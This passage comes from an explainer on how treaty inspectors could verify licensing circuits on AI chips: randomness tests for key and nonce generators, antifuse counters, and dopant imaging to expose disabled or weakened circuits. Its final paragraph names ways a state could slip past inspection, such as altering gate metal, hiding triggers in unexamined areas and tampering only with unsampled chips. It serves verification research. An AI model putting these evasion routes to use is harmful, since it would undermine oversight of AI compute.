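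A generator that makes secret keys is harder to test this way. A circuit that signs reports of a chip's activity might generate a single key and use it permanently, so the inspector would get only one sample from each chip. With 1,000 sampled chips and n = 32, the chance of finding a repeat is about 0.01 per cent. The treaty could make repeats easier to find by requiring the state to register the public half of every chip's key, which doesn't reveal the secret half. A register of a million chips would then contain more than 100 matching pairs.

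If no samples repeat, the inspector learns only that the generator is not extremely weak. The number of samples needed doubles with every two additional unpredictable bits, so this test soon becomes impractical and the inspector has to examine the generator's circuit. Petrie's version uses a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing varies slightly with electrical noise, and Petrie cites a design with only 70 transistors. An inspector could probe every transistor in a generator that small, although correct transistors would not prove that the noise is unpredictable.

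Petrie acknowledges that random-number generators are difficult to verify and suggests including some blocks that don't need one. Such a block would form each nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used. It would store the count in antifuses, tiny links that the chip can permanently switch on. About 2,000 antifuses would last for five years of daily licences. The inspector could predict every nonce from such a block and treat any other value as a fault. Petrie warns that writing to the antifuses needs a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which someone might disable. The inspector should check that the block refuses a used licence even when this supply fails.

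#### Which step would expose the disabled circuit

Testing the chip electrically without a licence would most likely expose a circuit that does nothing. Baker expects that inspectors would have to verify both the presence and the integrity of on-chip mechanisms. An image showing the right block in the right place helps verify only presence.

If the circuit passes its electrical tests, the inspector's best chance is to examine a few complete blocks in detail. Reading the dopants in five blocks of 10,000 gates would take about 12 hours at the 180 nm rate. This should reveal a generator weakened by Becker and colleagues' method, because that method changes the dopant type in hundreds of transistors. The inspector would also rank the contacts for cross-sectioning and trace the wires that leave each block.

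A more moderately weakened generator could still pass inspection if the state had altered the metal of its transistor gates instead of the dopants. A trigger could also pass if it were hidden in a part of the chip that the inspector had not agreed to examine. A change confined to a few chips outside the sample could pass too, though so few chips would be of little use for training a large AI model.
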